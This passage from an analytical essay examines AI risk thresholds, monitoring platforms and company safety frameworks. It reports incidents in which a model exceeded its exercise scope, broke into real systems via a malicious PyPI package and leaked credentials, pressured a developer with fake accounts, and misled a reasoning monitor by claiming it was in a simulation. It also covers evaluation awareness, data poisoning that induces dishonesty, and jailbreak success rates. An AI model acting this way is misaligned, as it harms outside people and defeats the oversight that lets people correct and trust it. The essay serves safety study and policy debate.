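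The cyber scores are harder to compare across years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on PACEbench with 0.335, which gives a safety score of 0.665. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored 0.417 in 2025, so the newer one appears safer. But the laboratory had since added 17 harder scenarios, for a total of 32, and seems to have changed the weights too. In 2025, attacks on single flaws and on defended targets counted for 30 per cent each, and attacks across several machines or in linked stages for 20 per cent each. The 2026 totals fit the reverse, with 20 per cent for each of the first two and 30 per cent for each of the others. Under the old weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 0.38. A yellow line set at 0.5 on the old test therefore has no clear meaning on the new one, and cut-offs will have to be reset each time a test is improved.

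The laboratory added a self-replication scenario in which an agent has scarce resources and faces repeated threats of termination. It also found that contaminating as little as 1 to 5 per cent of training data with bad data made models dishonest on unrelated subjects.

The biggest addition was a set of mitigations. In one experiment, an attacking agent searched a computer system for flaws while a defending agent repaired them, and after several rounds the defence succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. In another, the researchers used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train models to resist persuasion, which reduced shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62 per cent. Both results are encouraging, but the measures make systems harder to break into and models harder to persuade without making an attacker's model less capable. Measures aimed at the risky system itself did less well. Safety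 reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection when agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools.

The laboratory's website still lists version 1.5 as the current one, so its latest published tests cover models available by 31 January 2026.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Zones assigned on a single date quickly become outdated, and the laboratory warned in 2025 that its thresholds could be obsolete within months. Concordia AI, its partner on the framework, launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models from 15 leading developers over time. The platform reports a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index for each of four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

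Scoring capability and safety separately avoids the worst fault of the 1 − *h* score, because a very capable model can still be rated low risk if its safeguards are good. In the first findings, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four domains, although they include some of the most capable models. Reasoning models in general had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores, which is the imbalance that the AI-45° Law warns against.

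Over the preceding year, the highest risk index recorded for any model rose by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. The summary gives no formula for the index, so it is hard to know how much more danger a 50 per cent rise represents. The figures also track a running maximum, which can never fall, so they hide improvements in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, whose indices rose and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry.

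The individual test results are easier to interpret. Only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful requests in a biology test, and 35 per cent refused fewer than a fifth. The top score on CyBench rose from 25 to 40 per cent within a year. Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition, a score of 40 per cent equals a safety score of 0.6, which is exactly on the yellow line. Concordia AI may have run the test under different conditions, so the top-scoring model's zone is uncertain, but the result suggests that the margin the laboratory found in July 2025 had almost disappeared by the end of that year.

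The headlines became more worrying in 2026. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The August headline does not name the threshold, which may not match any of the laboratory's yellow lines. A severalfold rise is far larger than the 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, but some of it could come from the new version if Concordia AI changed the tests or the formula.

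## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

Leading AI companies take a third view, that a model with a dangerous ability may be built and used as long as its safeguards match the danger. Their safety frameworks are published policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must put specified safeguards in place.

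### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's framework has two levels: "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first gave this rating on 1 September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened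 browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table of thresholds. One covers models that can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

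The threshold for automated AI research is the most precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. The policy also says that earlier thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible. These would serve as yellow lines, although the policy doesn't call them that.

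The best argument for the companies' view is that defenders need the same hacking skill as attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. A ban on models with this hacking skill would take them away from a bank's security team, which would still face attackers using models from developers who ignored the ban.

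OpenAI's threshold also led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. In tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once in eight attempts about half the time. OpenAI therefore adds further layers of protection, such as programs that screen conversations and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

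### What the line is drawn on

The Beijing cyber red line forbids an ability, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 red line describes an outcome, real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The companies assess what a model can do with its safeguards in place, so a model that crosses the Beijing line can still be within the line by their measure.

Claude Mythos 5 is a good example. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises with their cyber safeguards switched off. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

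Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database.

| What the cyber line is drawn on | Evidence on Mythos 5 | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | It entered one company's database but caused no large-scale destruction | No |
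| Ability | It carried out the whole intrusion without human help | Probably |
| Ability net of safeguards | The filters on the public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the attack | No, while the filters are on |

The second answer is only "probably" because the Beijing line requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the harm the same skill could do depends on the target.

The third answer is less reassuring than it looks, because the filters were off when the harm occurred. Testers switch filters off to measure a model's full ability, so the model is least protected while they are drawing out its most dangerous skills. A company that counts safeguards in a model's favour has to show that they work everywhere the model runs, including in its own tests. OpenAI accepts part of this, since it also requires protection against unauthorised actions by its models during internal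 development.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

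Safeguards also vary in strength. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Filters run by the developer don't help if someone steals the model's weights. For models whose weights anyone can download, ability is almost the same with safeguards as without them.

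Attacking the safeguards could settle this dispute. Independent teams would need to spend months trying to get the forbidden help from a model and to steal its weights, all with the safeguards on. If skilled, well-funded teams kept failing, and no serious incident occurred during testing or internal use, it would be reasonable to base the line on what a model can do with its safeguards on. If they succeeded even occasionally with a model capable of catastrophic harm, the line would have to be based on what the model can do without safeguards.

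### Whether the warning comes in time

A simple condition shows whether a yellow line leaves developers enough time to act. Let *G* be the gap between the lines, *v* the speed of progress, *T* the interval between tests and *S* the time needed to add safeguards. The warning is certain to come in time if

*G* / *v* > *T* + *S*

The left side is the time available. The testing interval is on the right because a model may cross the yellow line the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one.

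Suppose the yellow and red lines are 6 points apart, models gain 14 points a year, testers run tests every 3 months and safeguards take 4 months to put in place. The developer has 6/14 of a year, or about 5 months, between the two lines, but may need up to 7 months if a model crosses the yellow line just after a test. If the crossing is equally likely at any moment between two tests, the warning comes early enough only about 38 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce the longest time needed to 5 months, which is just short enough. Widening the gap to a little over 8 points would also give the developer enough time, but more models would face the stricter rules earlier.

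The same condition shows the value of a precaution that OpenAI took in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company began planning as though each new model could reach High, after its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months. A developer that assumes its next model is past the yellow line doesn't have to wait for a test result, so *T* drops out of the condition.

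In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. About six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI then needed only several more weeks to prepare Astra's safeguards, but it had been strengthening its safeguards with every launch since February. A developer starting from nothing in August would have needed longer. OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

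Outside testing slowed at a bad time, because OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating while AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI paused them after its incident and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI's own results suggest very fast progress. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The same model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke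 in on every completed run.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

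The models had an easier task because no security team was watching for intruders and a setup error gave them more internal access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. These are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to a live, defended company. They matter less for comparing the models, although AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The models went from never succeeding to always succeeding between two generations, which leaves very little room for a yellow line on this test.

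The results are not comparable, so they do not show that models have now gone from green to red on the Shanghai scale. The laboratory's cyber zones rest mainly on short puzzles and have no red cut-off. AISI counts complete break-ins to a whole network over many hours. OpenAI's Critical rating rests partly on experts' judgement of attacks on real software. Thesis9 notes that AISI cannot even say precisely how much harder its December network was than its April one.

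Results for a single model vary just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of the "Medium", 39 per cent of the "Hard" and none of the "Elite". It did better on Hard than on Medium, so even the labels within one test don't reliably rank difficulty.

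Testers could settle the question of timing with dated measurements. They would have to keep a few tests unchanged, run them on every new model and some old ones, and record when models first crossed each line and how long developers took to add working safeguards. If the time between the lines was longer than *T* + *S* in nearly every case, yellow lines would be giving warning early enough.

### Tests that models recognise

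All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in their AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

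A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure does not prove that the results are wrong. A more worrying measure comes from Anthropic's examination of the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. Awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

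Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 PyPI attack. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

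Researchers could separate the two by changing only whether the model believes it is being tested. They could suppress its internal signs of test awareness, or give it tasks it cannot tell from real work, and then count harmful actions again. If the rate stayed at 30 per cent, the tests would be capturing how the model acts when it does not think it is being tested. If it rose to 60 per cent, a model that tests placed below a red line could easily be above it. Incident rates in ordinary use would be a further check.

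### Whether anyone stops

Even a trustworthy warning is useless if the developer ignores it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an executive also said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes risk reports and grades itself against safety goals it also publishes. It keeps some commitments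 that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in 2026 after its agents compromised another company's systems, and held back some larger training runs for longer. But those stops were short and voluntary. Anthropic's reasoning also supports the prohibitions that the scientists in Beijing wanted, since a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of stopping first.

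Companies can also change their voluntary thresholds. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between early April and early July 2026, and it lists a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among its May changes. Some revision is sensible as researchers learn more, but outsiders need to be able to tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

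The written policies are weak by outside standards. A study of 12 companies' safety frameworks scored them between 8 and 34 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats setting thresholds as unfinished work, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough, which is close to what the scientists proposed in Venice.

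Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen. The decisive evidence will come when a company reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards and a rival is close behind. If the company stopped for months at real commercial cost, and outside auditors confirmed it, that would show a company can keep to a voluntary threshold. If it kept training, or raised the threshold shortly before its model reached it, the case for letting companies set and enforce their own lines would be very hard to defend.
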